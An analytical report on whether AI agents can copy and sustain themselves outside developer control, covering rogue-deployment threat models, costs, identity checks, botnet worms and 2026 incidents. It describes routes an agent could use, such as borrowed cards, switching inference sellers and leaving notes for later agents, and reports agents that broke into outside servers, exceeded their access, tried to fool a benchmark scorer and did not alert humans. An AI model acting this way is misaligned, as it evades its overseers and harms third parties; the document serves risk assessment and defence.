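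People who worry about personality self-replicators expect them to appear before agents that carry their own weights, and the Palisade results support that expectation. Most of Claude Opus 4.5's runs failed while it was trying to get the installed model to reply. An agent that buys inference skips that stage because the seller keeps the model running. It can also use the best closed models instead of open ones that are several months behind. Buying inference requires less engineering than the other routes out of a developer's systems.

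The argument also holds that the copies would evolve. Each copy can edit its own text files, so the copies will come to differ. Those whose files lead them to make more copies, or to attract less attention, will become more common even if no agent set out to spread. This only works if the copies already have a reproduction number above one, since a population that is dying out has little time to adapt. Even then, the likely harm is scams, spam and wasted computing power, which is closer to the harm from computer viruses than from a superhuman AI at large.

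The main weakness of a personality self-replicator is its dependence on whoever sells it inference. Each request contains the agent's instructions and the record of its work, so the seller can read what the agent is for and what it is doing. The seller can also search other accounts for the same instructions. Closing an account immediately stops every copy that uses it, so 50 copies sharing one account are no safer from this than a single copy.

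However, a harness can switch to another seller with little more than a new address and access key. Several companies may sell the same open-weight model, and none can stop the others from selling it. The weaker models are also cheaper. AISI estimated that one of its 100-million-token hacking runs cost about $85 on Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 on GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro. An agent that lost access to a closed model could continue on one of these weaker models, though it would make more mistakes.

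Switching still requires an account with the new seller and a way to pay. But a seller has to notice the agent before closing its account, and an agent that pays its bills and does no obvious harm looks much like any other customer's software. A population of such agents would be vulnerable once sellers began to look for them, but a single copy could last a week if one account stayed open that long.

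### Starting copies inside an AI company

An agent that works inside an AI company may be able to launch more agents through the company's own serving system, without the weights file or an outside seller. The company already runs its models on its own servers, and an agent that helps with research often has permission to start jobs there. A two-person rule on access to the weights doesn't prevent this, because the agent never has to open the file.

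METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses this danger at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the notes a model writes as it works through a problem). The companies also supplied unpublished information about what the models could do and how staff used them. METR ran its own tests and drew on published ones. It then judged whether the agents in use between 16 February and 16 March 2026 had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment, and how well such a deployment would withstand various levels of security.

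METR concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for small rogue deployments, but that "they did not have the means to make them highly robust". METR did not report that any agent had started such a deployment.

According to 80,000 Hours, the agents could start a small deployment by getting roughly as much computing power as the employee they worked for, setting up machines to run more agents on it, and hiding this from a user who wasn't looking closely. Most of this is ordinary engineering. The most capable models METR tested completed almost all of its software tasks, including some that take a professional 10 or 20 hours.

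To make the deployment robust, an agent would have to keep its passwords valid, maintain spare copies and stay in contact with them for weeks, without making a mistake serious enough to prompt an investigation. The agents did badly at this. METR's researchers saw them draw attention to themselves through clumsy attempts at concealment and give incoherent explanations. One researcher wrote 32 plans for avoiding detection at Anthropic, half good and half bad, and the company's best internal models did little better than chance at telling them apart, so they would probably struggle to write a good plan themselves.

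METR found the agents much weaker at tasks where they could not safely improve by trial and error. An agent writing code can run it, see it fail and try again, but an agent in hiding can't test whether it has been noticed without risking detection. The agents also did badly at harmless open-ended work. 80,000 Hours reports that when METR's testers gave Claude Opus 4.7 four days of internet access and $5,000 and told it to make as much money as possible, it made none in any of four runs.

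The report is strong evidence in one respect, because METR saw models and information that outsiders normally don't. METR also acknowledges the report's limits. The companies had no right to approve the final text, but they could remove unpublished details and, until they agreed to the release of their information, withdraw without public notice. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so readers can't tell from the report which was most exposed.

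The verdict is now nine months old, and METR expected rogue deployments to become considerably harder to remove within months. If time horizons have doubled every 3.6 months since March, they are now more than five times as long. But time horizons mostly measure well-defined technical work of the kind the agents could already do in March. How much harder a rogue deployment would now be to remove depends on whether the agents' judgement has improved as fast, which can't be inferred from time horizons. METR tentatively planned a second assessment for late 2026.

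## Access to money and machines, and staying online

An agent that runs a model outside an AI company has to pay for hardware or take somebody else's. Sceptics object that it could do neither for long, because it has no money, passport or computer of its own. Most replication experiments can't settle this, because the researchers supplied the machines. *SOCK* (2025) criticises earlier experiments for under-representing real constraints such as computing power and its cost.

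### METR's rogue replication scenario

METR examined the objection in its November 2024 post, *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*. The scenario starts when a capable model gets out of its developer's control, because the developer publishes the weights, a thief steals them, or the model copies them out itself. Agents running on the model then earn money and buy computing power to run more agents. They spread across many hidden clusters of machines so that nobody can shut them all down. Eventually they are numerous enough to do serious harm.

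METR looked for a barrier that would reliably stop this process and found none. For income, it considered business email compromise, in which criminals pose as a supplier or manager to trick a company into paying them. METR estimated that agents with 5% of this market would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. That may be somewhat high. Victims reported losses of about $2.9 billion to the FBI in 2023, and 5% of that is $145 million, although many victims never report.

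If the agents made $200 million a year and spent it renting H100s, a common type of data-centre graphics processor, at $2.50 an hour each, they could run about 9,100 of them all year. At two processors per copy, that is enough for roughly 4,600 copies. For comparison, xAI's Colossus data centre alone had about 200,000 processors in 2025.

METR didn't think the lack of a legal identity would stop the agents either. It expected them to get past basic customer checks or buy gaming processors from ordinary shops, and estimated that these processors made up about a tenth of the computing power then available for inference. After talking to experts, it concluded that agents that competently used known methods of staying anonymous could probably hide most of their clusters.

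That conclusion depends heavily on agents acting "competently", and sixteen months later METR's own study of agents inside AI companies found them clumsy at concealment. The income estimate starts from a share of an existing criminal market, so it also assumes competence, in this case that agents can already compete with experienced human gangs. It does not explain how the first copy would pay its bills before it earns anything.

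METR said it was not prioritizing this scenario, even without a decisive barrier to it. It still considered some of the abilities involved worth testing, because they could make other dangers worse. Judging by the numbers above, one reason to rank the scenario lower is that a few thousand copies on rented processors would have far less computing power than the leading AI companies, and probably worse models. An agent already working inside one of those companies has better hardware within reach and may not need to leave.

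### Crime or computing power

AI safety researchers debated the same scenario on an online forum in 2024. One participant thought governments would struggle to stop agents from committing profitable crimes but could fairly easily stop them from paying for computing power. The participant also argued that a larger population of agents would be easier to detect, and that if countries could agree to slow AI development, they could also agree to cut off rogue agents' supply of processors.

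Others thought computing power would be much harder to control. To cut off the supply, authorities would have to police the rental of ordinary eight-processor servers, and one participant reported renting three of these the week before without any identity check. At $2.50 per processor-hour, those 24 processors would cost $1,440 a day and could run 12 two-processor copies. Another participant pointed out that huge numbers of gaming and data-centre processors were already privately owned and untracked. This participant expected a population divided into dozens or hundreds of independent cells to be as hard to eliminate as insurgent groups and hacker networks have been.

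The two sides disagreed less than it seems. The participant who predicted resilient cells claimed only that people would find it difficult to remove all the rogue agents. This participant did not expect the agents to get even 5% of the world's processors, and did not claim that they could do great damage. That is compatible with the view that controls on computing power would keep the population small.

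People who doubt that controls would work have the better argument about a single copy that has to last a week, because the agent needs only one careless seller. One rental in 2024 doesn't show how many careless sellers there are now, but a control is weak if it depends on every seller being careful. A population of thousands would need many careless sellers or a few very large accounts, and sellers have good reason to find out who their largest customers are.

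One participant also guessed that an agent would need to be a decent but not outstanding software engineer to replicate by itself. By that standard, current agents already have the engineering skill, so something else must be holding them back.

### What a copy costs

Two H100 processors have 160 gigabytes of memory between them, enough for a model with 122 billion parameters stored at one byte each. At an assumed $2.50 an hour per processor, they cost

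2 × 24 × $2.50 = $120 a day.

Prices vary between sellers and change often. The same pair would cost $96 a day at $2 an hour each and $192 at $4. The table uses $2.50 an hour for every H100 and assumes 40 cents an hour for a gaming processor.

| Model | Hardware | Cost per day | Cost per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 billion parameters, half a byte each | One gaming processor with 24 gigabytes | $9.60 | $67 |
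| 122 billion parameters, one byte each | Two H100s | $120 | $840 |
| 320 billion parameters, half a byte each | Three H100s | $180 | $1,260 |
| A very large model of 10 terabytes | 160 H100s | $9,600 | $67,200 |

The last row comes from a calculation in the 2024 debate. A participant asked whether such a model could run on 20 separate eight-processor servers joined by ordinary data-centre connections, with each server holding part of the model and passing its intermediate results to the next. The participant concluded that the connections would be just about fast enough. If so, the cost is a much bigger obstacle than the engineering, because an agent would need almost $10,000 a day.

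Agents that move only their harness, as discussed in *Personality Self-Replicators*, pay for inference instead of processors. The AI Security Institute's cost estimates for its hacking tests suggest that a copy using 20 million tokens a day would pay roughly $17 a day for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $9 for GLM-5.2 or 24 cents for DeepSeek V4-Pro, plus a little for a small server.

A copy can last a week without earning anything. That week costs a few dollars for inference or $840 for two good processors, and a working agent may already have access to that much through its user's or employer's accounts. A copy needs income only if it has to run for months or pay for more copies.

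### What agents have earned

Claude Opus 4.7 failed to make any money with the $5,000 that METR gave it. Running a copy would have cost $120 a day, so the $5,000 would have kept one running for 41 days if spent only on that, longer than if the agent had used the money to try to do business.

Agents have done better at running small shops. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), an agent built on Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed a shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop lost money, partly because the agent sold goods below cost and gave discounts to almost anyone who asked. Anthropic then gave the shop newer models and better tools, and by December 2025 it was usually profitable. But people had given the agent its premises, its customers and a legal business to work for.

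Andon Labs, the company that ran the shop with Anthropic, also has a simulated version called Vending-Bench 2. Each agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine business for a simulated year. When Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, it finished with an average of about $8,000, a profit of roughly $21 a day. That would pay for a gaming processor but only about a sixth of the cost of two H100s. The result probably understates what today's agents could earn, since the models have improved and there is a limit to what a vending machine can make. On the other hand, the simulation leaves out obstacles such as suppliers that ask for a company registration.

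Competition is another reason to expect honest work to pay badly. If a rogue copy of an open-weight model offers to write code, its customers can buy the same model's work from an inference seller at a price close to the cost of running it. The copy has the same running costs and none of the seller's economies of scale, so it can't charge much more than it spends unless it has something customers can't get from the seller, such as a good reputation or a harness that is unusually good at one job. Fraud avoids this competition because the victim isn't choosing between suppliers. That may be why METR looked to crime for its income estimate.

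A population of agents that funds itself can grow only as fast as its savings allow. Suppose each copy earns $150 a day, spends $120 and needs $840 to pay for a new copy's first week. It saves $30 a day and can afford one new copy every 28 days. If sellers close the average account sooner than that, the population shrinks. If each copy earned $240 a day, it could afford a new copy every week. Once an agent covers its costs, small improvements in earning ability can therefore make a large difference to growth. However, no published test shows an agent covering its costs without human backing.

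### Identity checks and borrowed accounts

To combat money laundering, most countries require banks to identify their customers. Payment firms usually have to do the same before a business can accept cards. Banks and payment firms ask for an identity document or company papers and compare them with official records, and some also ask for a live image of the applicant's face. These checks link each account to a person or company that the authorities can find.

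Sellers of computing power generally have weaker duties to check their customers. The US Commerce Department proposed a rule in January 2024 that would make cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. The European Union's money-laundering rules cover banks, payment firms and cryptocurrency businesses, but they don't treat ordinary cloud companies as financial businesses. The same is true of the stricter regulation due to replace most of those rules in July 2027. Cloud companies do have commercial reasons to check their customers, since criminals often rent servers with stolen cards. But some check much more strictly than others, and a seller that is mainly worried about unpaid bills may be satisfied with a card that works.

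In early 2025, identity checks stopped the agents that Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues tested for RepliBench. Better coding doesn't directly get an agent past these checks. Either someone with a real identity has to take part, knowingly or not, or the agent has to deceive the people or software doing the check. An assessor could reasonably treat identity checks as a strong barrier for an agent that starts with nothing.

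Few working agents start with no access to money or machines. Cloud companies check a customer's identity when the customer opens an account, and after that they rely mostly on passwords, spending limits and software that looks for unusual behaviour. If an employee lets an agent use their firm's cloud account, the firm has already passed the identity check. The agent doesn't have to pretend to be anyone, because cloud companies expect software to log in and start servers for customers.

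People can face the same situation when they give personal agents spending accounts. A man might give his agent a card with a limit of $500 a month to book his travel and pay for small subscriptions. The agent could also use the card to rent a server. The full $500 would rent two H100s for just over four days or a gaming processor for 52 days. The limit would protect him from a large bill, but it wouldn't prevent a small model from running for well over a week, and he might not see the charge until his next statement.

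Payment companies have begun to let users give agents narrower permission to spend money. Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced in 2025, gives an agent a substitute card number tied to that agent and to what the user has allowed. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, from the same year, uses signed records of what the user authorised, which a shop or bank can check before accepting a payment. If a user has authorised only a train ticket to Leeds, the agent can't use that permission to rent a server.

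These systems protect users only to the extent that they keep the agent's permissions narrow. Someone who wants an agent to handle whatever comes up will be tempted to authorise almost any purchase, and an agent that maintains software may need to rent servers for that work. A payment check can then confirm that the agent is allowed to spend the money, but not that the user wanted it to rent that particular server.

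The disadvantage of a borrowed account for the agent is that it is tied to a person who can close it. The owner can cancel his card in a minute, and the cloud company can email him if it notices something odd. An agent using his account could easily start a copy but would struggle to protect it. It could plausibly last a week this way, but a lasting population would need accounts whose owners never look at them, or hardware the agent doesn't pay for.

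### Running on captured devices

A worm like the Toronto one in Import AI runs on captured hardware, which avoids both paying for computing and passing an identity check. Zhou and Freeman call data-centre processors a clear, high-value target for such malware, but they argue that it could also manage without those processors. Cheap household devices are numerous and often badly secured, and their owners rarely check what is running on them.

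The difficulty is speed. The 15 television boxes in the Anthropic demonstration cost about $825 together and produced 0.39 tokens a second, or

0.39 × 86,400 ≈ 34,000 tokens a day.

At that rate, a group of boxes could produce about 67 replies a day, at 500 tokens each. The Toronto worm needed hundreds of calls to its model for each machine it attacked. If a target took 300 replies of that length, the group would need about four and a half days to produce them, not counting the time the model takes to read its instructions and the results of its commands.

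Smaller models are faster but less capable. Saxton got 13 tokens a second from a 1-billion-parameter model on a single board with 4 gigabytes of memory, about 33 times the speed of the 15 boxes together, but the model couldn't keep to a list of three household devices. An agent on such hardware has to choose between a model too slow to do much and one that makes too many mistakes.

Anthropic's estimates agree with the rough figure of several days. According to Red Code's *Anthropic warns self-replicating AI could spread to your smart devices* (2026), the researchers estimated that preparing devices for inference would take 28 to 51 hours with the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model and 71 to 150 hours with the 26-billion-parameter Gemma model. If every group of devices prepared one more group in that time and nobody removed any, the number of devices would double every 1.2 to 2.1 days with the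 smaller model and every 3 to 6.3 days with the larger one.

At that rate, the larger model would take 50 to 106 days to spread to as many devices as a large botnet, which is a collection of captured devices under common control. 量子位 reports that one botnet, Kimwolf, infected more than 2 million devices at its peak, many of them cheap television boxes. Divided into groups of 15, 2 million devices would make about 133,000 groups, and a population starting from a single group would have to double 17 times to reach that number. This estimate favors the agent, since it assumes that every installation works and that vulnerable devices never run short.

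The published total for such a botnet's computing power needs correcting. 量子位 gives it as 80,000 tokens a second, equal to 40 H100s. But at the speed measured in the demonstration, 133,000 groups would produce

133,000 × 0.39 ≈ 52,000 tokens a second,

which is equal to about 26 H100s on the same conversion. The higher total implies 0.6 tokens a second per group. The researchers may have assumed that the boxes could be kept busier by working on several requests at once, or that the devices would be somewhat faster than the ones they bought.

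Either way, the total is small. Forty H100s would cost $2,400 a day to rent at $2.50 an hour each, and 26 would cost $1,560. An agent would have to capture 2 million devices to get computing power that a medium-sized company could rent with a credit card. The botnet's power would also be spread across many weak devices, so it could run many slow copies of a modest model but could not run one strong model quickly.

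Slow copies could still do damage through tasks where speed hardly matters, such as sending fraudulent emails or waiting for a password to appear in a file. The botnet could also do everything botnets already do without a language model, such as flooding websites with traffic. But capturing household devices looks like a far worse way for an agent to get powerful hardware than using one company's cloud account.

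Some security specialists doubt that the experiments support even this much. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the operating system Rocky Linux. He points out that the researchers' own software launched the agents, that the prompts told them to spread, and that the target devices required no login. "The experiment was engineered to succeed," he wrote. Kurtzer is right that the experiment doesn't show a worm that could spread today. But many real devices are also badly secured, as Kimwolf's size shows, and ordinary malware got onto them without a language model. His objection is stronger against the idea that an agent would start spreading unprompted.

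Air and colleagues also acknowledge that an agent acting on its own initiative faces barriers that a worm released by people does not. The people who release a worm can prepare its tools, choose easy targets and pay for the first machine.

### How people stopped earlier worms

Air and colleagues warn that "there is no single off switch" once copies run on machines with many different owners, and Zhou and Freeman make the same point about household devices. The history of computer worms partly supports them. People have rarely removed every copy of a successful worm, but they can stop a worm from growing, or make it harmless, without finding every copy.

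Growth stops when the reproduction number falls below one. If defenders protect a fraction *f* of the machines that a worm could otherwise enter, the number falls from *R* to *R* × (1 − *f*), so they need

*f* > 1 − 1/*R*.

If each copy of an agent makes six attempts to replicate and 19% of attempts succeed, it produces an average of 1.14 new copies. At this reproduction number, defenders could stop the population from growing by protecting just over 12% of its targets. At a reproduction number of 4, they would have to protect more than 75%.

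Defenders can also remove copies faster. A population that would double every *D* days without removals stops growing when the average copy lasts less than *D*/ln 2, or about 1.44 × *D*, days. For the larger model on television boxes, this limit is between 4.3 and 9 days. Defenders had far less time against older worms. Slammer, which spread in January 2003, doubled about every 8.5 seconds at first and reached most vulnerable machines within ten minutes, before anyone could respond.

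The Conficker worm, which appeared in November 2008, shows why a software fix alone may not be enough to stop a worm. Microsoft had published a fix about a month earlier, but Conficker still infected millions of computers whose owners had not installed it. A group of companies and researchers then blocked or took over the internet addresses from which the copies were supposed to receive orders. The worm's makers could no longer use most of the copies, but hundreds of thousands of computers were still infected a decade later, mostly old machines that nobody updated.

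Police have also disrupted botnets that have no central server, although this is harder and usually requires several countries to cooperate. In GameOver Zeus, which criminals used to steal banking details, infected computers passed orders to one another. In 2014 the FBI and its partners in other countries interfered with those connections and redirected the computers to servers that investigators controlled.

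Botnets can survive attempts to remove them. In January 2021, police from eight countries took over the servers behind Emotet, a botnet that criminals used to deliver other malware. They later used those servers to send the infected computers a file that removed Emotet. By November Emotet was back, because some of the people behind it were still free and could rebuild it. Mirai took over cameras and home routers in 2016. Restarting a device removed it, but a device that kept its factory password was soon infected again. After Mirai's makers published the code, other criminals produced their own versions.

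### What an adaptive agent would change

An agent would weaken some of these defences. Conficker's copies could do little without new orders, but an agent carries its instructions in its harness and can keep working after losing contact with every other copy. Pan and colleagues note of their own experiments that a system that copies its full weights can survive on a local network with no outside connection. Disconnecting an infected network stops the copies from spreading beyond it, but somebody still has to find and delete them.

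An agent could also try a different flaw after a repair, as the Toronto worm did when it used security notices published after its model's training. The reproduction number would then recover after each repair. If the agent had started by itself, the police would have no operator to arrest. The Palisade chain left copies in four countries, and The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that the researchers expected this to make shutting down such an agent a jurisdictional nightmare.

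The size of the model helps the defenders. The Slammer worm was 376 bytes long and fit in a single message. An 8-billion-parameter model at half a byte per parameter takes up 4 gigabytes, about ten million times as much. 量子位 reports that the researchers expect internet providers to be able to spot a television box that suddenly sends and receives gigabytes of data. A box that streams films also receives gigabytes, so the data it sends is probably the better warning sign. An agent could download the weights from a public website instead of copying them from the previous device, but the website's owner might notice thousands of television boxes downloading the same file.

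Red Code also recommends watching for consumer devices that run heavy computations for a long time, and using decoy devices to capture the software as it spreads. Internet providers could then disconnect infected customers, even those who don't understand what has happened. Banning the sale of connected devices with weak default passwords, as Britain has done, reduces *R* for every worm that depends on those passwords, whether or not it uses a language model.

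Slow growth gives defenders time for all this only if somebody is responsible for the devices. A company can disconnect an infected server the same afternoon, but the owner of a $55 television box may never learn that it is infected, and its manufacturer may never issue an update. Nobody cares much about these devices, which makes them a poor source of computing power but a good place for a copy to survive. Nine days would be a long time for a copy to last on a well-run company network, but a copy on a television box could easily last for months.

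Rented machines are fast enough for a strong model, but the company that owns them can delete a copy within seconds of deciding to. A copy therefore does best by behaving like an ordinary customer. The famous takedowns are a poor guide to how long it would last, because in each of them people were looking for a botnet that had already harmed many victims. A single copy that pays its bill and attacks nobody gives them no reason to start looking. The person most likely to discover it is the one whose card it uses, and in many households and companies that person checks the charges once a month.

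## What the incidents of 2026 show

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing took over other companies' machines and kept control of some for days. OpenAI did not discover that its agents were responsible until 20 July, more than a week after the attack began. Nobody had told the agents to attack, so the incident is better evidence about propensity than Palisade's experiments, in which the researchers ordered the agents to replicate.

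Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August. OpenAI published a technical report, and two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) after spending six days at the company.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI had given the agents tasks from a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent has to use a specific flaw in a program to retrieve hidden data, called the flag. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of these agents, each in its own closed environment. To measure what the models could do, it switched off the filters that normally block hacking. About 95% of the agents that later joined the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

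Many of the tasks probably had no solution. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be attacked through the intended flaw. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

On 8 July, an agent stuck on one of these tasks found it could leave notes for other agents in a shared service they used for installing software, and it asked them for ideas. About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board, and by 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They gave one another assignments, vetoed plans and worked out a way to prove who had written a message. Agents also exploited previously unknown software flaws to get past the controls that kept them off the internet.

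Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the benchmark's paper, and they expected an automated scorer to check their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way, so hundreds of agents began looking for ways to fool the scorer. Some thought private data on Hugging Face might show how it worked, and one found Hugging Face login details that people had left exposed online.

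On 11 July, the agents began running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. About 700 agents joined the attack and ran code on 41 of the servers that process datasets. None of this could have raised their scores, because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how an agent got its flag.

The attack ended in stages. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all 11 that the investigators identified as the attack's main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but they suspect that something outside the agents ended the runs. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. Three days later, its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the attack to autonomous agents, but the company didn't know which model they used. OpenAI's security staff noticed unusual activity on their own systems on 19 July and the next day connected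 it to Hugging Face's announcement.

### Why the agents joined

Wijk and colleagues could read the agents' chains of thought, and they used AI to classify the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining during the busiest hour. An agent could give several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the scorer or get access to it | 97 |
| Find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
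| Get shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Explore whatever was there | 44 |
| Carry out another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Reset the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

About 60% of the agents acted mainly because of the scorer, and about 30% acted mainly to find solutions or earlier attempts. The list of reasons has no category for avoiding shutdown or for agents making copies of themselves. The investigators didn't have time to check the classifications in detail, but the analysis would probably have picked it up if many agents had written about wanting to survive.

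The agents' behaviour is stronger evidence against a drive to survive. Many risked their own runs so that others could learn from the results. Some agreed to shut down the program they were supposed to attack, to test whether a modified version would replace it. If the test failed, they couldn't finish their task. Many of these volunteers had less to lose than it seems, because they had already seen the flag and expected to fail anyway. The agent that first proposed another of these experiments backed out when its turn came, because the test might have spoiled its submission.

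Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Some refused, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes two that called the activity unethical or decided to stay out. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

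These numbers make it harder to estimate how often agents will try to deploy themselves. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, no more than 6% of them used the board. But nearly all the agents on the board when the attack began took part. An average rate per run can therefore be misleading, because one agent's discovery can change what hundreds of others do. Attempts at self-deployment might also come in clusters, with none in millions of runs and then many on the same day.

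OpenAI traces part of the behaviour to training. It found that the research model tried to probe its surroundings more often as one training run progressed, and that some of this cheating earned rewards. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a software library found the original, copied it and received a high score. This supports Wiblin's suggestion that agents could start unapproved copies of themselves simply because they have learned to use whatever helps with a task. In July, however, another copy would have helped very little, because the agents already had hundreds of collaborators but lacked information about the scorer.

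### What the agents left running

In their accounts of the attack, neither OpenAI nor Wijk and colleagues describe an agent copying model weights or starting a model on an outside machine. But the agents did keep control of outside machines. From 9 to 13 July, they used a container belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal to relay their traffic and launch attacks. Over the same days, they stored files in a stranger's account at another company. At Hugging Face, they installed a small program that fetched and carried out their instructions.

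That program was not a language model. Its instructions came from agents still running at OpenAI, and activity fell sharply when many of those agents' runs ended on 12 July. If the agents had deployed themselves, their copies would have kept running after those runs ended.

An agent had come somewhat closer in May, during unrelated research at OpenAI. It used exposed login details to set up a small web relay on Hugging Face's hosting service. The agent had deployed software on somebody else's hardware without permission, but the software only passed on web traffic. OpenAI has no evidence that the incident was connected to the July attack.

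The agents' notes and stolen keys outlasted the agents. OpenAI erased an earlier message board when it rebuilt the shared service in early July, but agents created a new one within days. On 19 July, agents running on a different research model found signing keys and code that earlier agents had left behind. They used these to regain administrator access to the service, then gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*, Cotra says these agents also appear to have finished a project that earlier agents had failed to complete.

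Semafor's *OpenAI hack shows emergent AI risks* (2026) describes agents handing off their efforts to two later generations, which operated undetected for weeks. OpenAI, not the earlier agents, started the later ones as part of its research, so it supplied the models and hardware each time. An agent inside an AI company may therefore be able to keep a project going without keeping a copy of itself running, by leaving instructions where the company's next agents will find them.

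The reports do least to rule out a hidden copy after 13 July, because the outside investigators examined nothing after that date and had agreed not to assess how far the agents had compromised OpenAI's systems. According to The Peak's *The tech world is getting nervous about AI safety*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel wrote that it is "totally consistent with public evidence" that agents set up lasting rogue deployments inside OpenAI after 12 July. He is right, but the evidence is also consistent with no such deployments. OpenAI's staff shut down six workloads that agents had created, removed 22 administrator accounts and began rebuilding the affected cluster. The rebuilding would have removed a copy on that cluster, but not one that had already moved elsewhere.

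OpenAI's clean-up also shows how easily a company can overlook a model that is hardly being used, even when it is actively looking for its own models on its own hardware. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported shutting down all work involving the research model's family and locking down the weights. Six days later, on 29 July, they found and shut down another version, which had been receiving little traffic. OpenAI doesn't describe this version as a rogue copy.

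### How far to trust the inquiry

Wijk and colleagues had unusually good access, including about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators had to use AI agents to read them. These readers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. They made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying, and the investigators couldn't rule out that the readers had lied.

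The records also had problems. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents disguised some of their commands. These were apparently small tests of a way to fool the scorer, but the investigators might have missed more skilful disguises. They couldn't question the main research model because OpenAI had blocked access to it. OpenAI could also remove unpublished details from their report, although the investigators say that, apart from the removals they point out, it cut nothing important to their conclusions.

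These limits barely weaken the main finding about motive. Agents wrote repeatedly about fooling the scorer, and they spent days on projects that make little sense unless that was their goal. It is less certain that no agent started a hidden copy, because outsiders have to rely mostly on OpenAI for that information.

### Claude's break-ins during security tests

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic searched the records of its own hacking tests. It reported three incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and later found a fourth. In all four, the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left it connected. Claude then broke into real systems.

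The incident involving Claude Mythos 5 is the most relevant to self-deployment, because the agent faced the kind of obstacle that identity checks create. According to Anthropic, it needed an email address to open an account on a public software repository, and a phone number to register the address. It tried to buy a number by using payment credentials and looking for cryptocurrency, but failed. It then found a free email service that the repository accepted, opened the account and published a malicious package. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the agent used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.

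Having no money or phone number delayed the agent but did not stop it, because it needed only one service that required neither. Similarly, an agent trying to rent a server needs only one careless seller. But a server with two good graphics processors is much harder to get than a free email address.

The other incidents had different causes. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target and deleted some of the company's records. An internal research model broke into third-party accounts but stopped after identifying them as real. The model usually continued the attack when Anthropic re-ran it from points in the same transcript, so it may have stopped the first time by chance. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

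Each run involved a single agent and lasted between 10 and 34 hours. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence, no cooperation between agents and no goal beyond the assigned task. The three July incidents consisted of six runs, which Anthropic found among roughly 141,000 transcripts, a rate of about one in 23,500. The rate among runs that had internet access may have been much higher. Both rates are for break-ins, and none of the six runs is known to have tried to copy a model.

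In July, Anthropic thought the models had attacked real systems because they believed these were part of a simulation. By September, it had learned more and concluded that the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. When researchers edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic's revision is a reason to be cautious about the motives reported for the Hugging Face attack too. Wijk and colleagues reconstructed those motives largely from what the agents wrote, and they couldn't run the same kind of test on the main model.

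Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions on the internet in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In that case, the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

The table compares the two best-documented cases with the conditions for self-deployment.

| Condition | OpenAI's agents in July | Claude Mythos 5 |
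|---|---|---|
| A model to run | OpenAI supplied it | Anthropic supplied it |
| Machines and money | Controlled outside machines for days without paying | Failed to get money, but got code onto 15 outside systems |
| Installation | Installed a control program, but no known model | Published a malicious package, but installed no known model |
| Upkeep | Kept one outside container for about four days | No known copy to maintain |
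| Survival against removal | Lost access when Hugging Face acted, though notes and keys at OpenAI lasted longer | No known copy to remove |
| An attempt takes place | Attacked unprompted, with no known attempt to copy a model | Attacked outside systems during a hacking task, with no known attempt to copy a model |

### OpenAI's September pause

OpenAI had another containment failure two months after the Hugging Face attack. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes how the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. An agent with internet access might be able to download an open-weight model or buy inference, so the incident was a step towards self-deployment, though limited access may not have been enough even to start a copy.

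The pause does show that a developer can stop its most important work for 11 days when it considers the risk serious. OpenAI has since cut off live internet access during frontier training and built a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. The system would quickly end an unapproved copy running as an ordinary job on OpenAI's cluster, but only after somebody noticed the job and gave the order.

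### Tests in which nobody asked for copies

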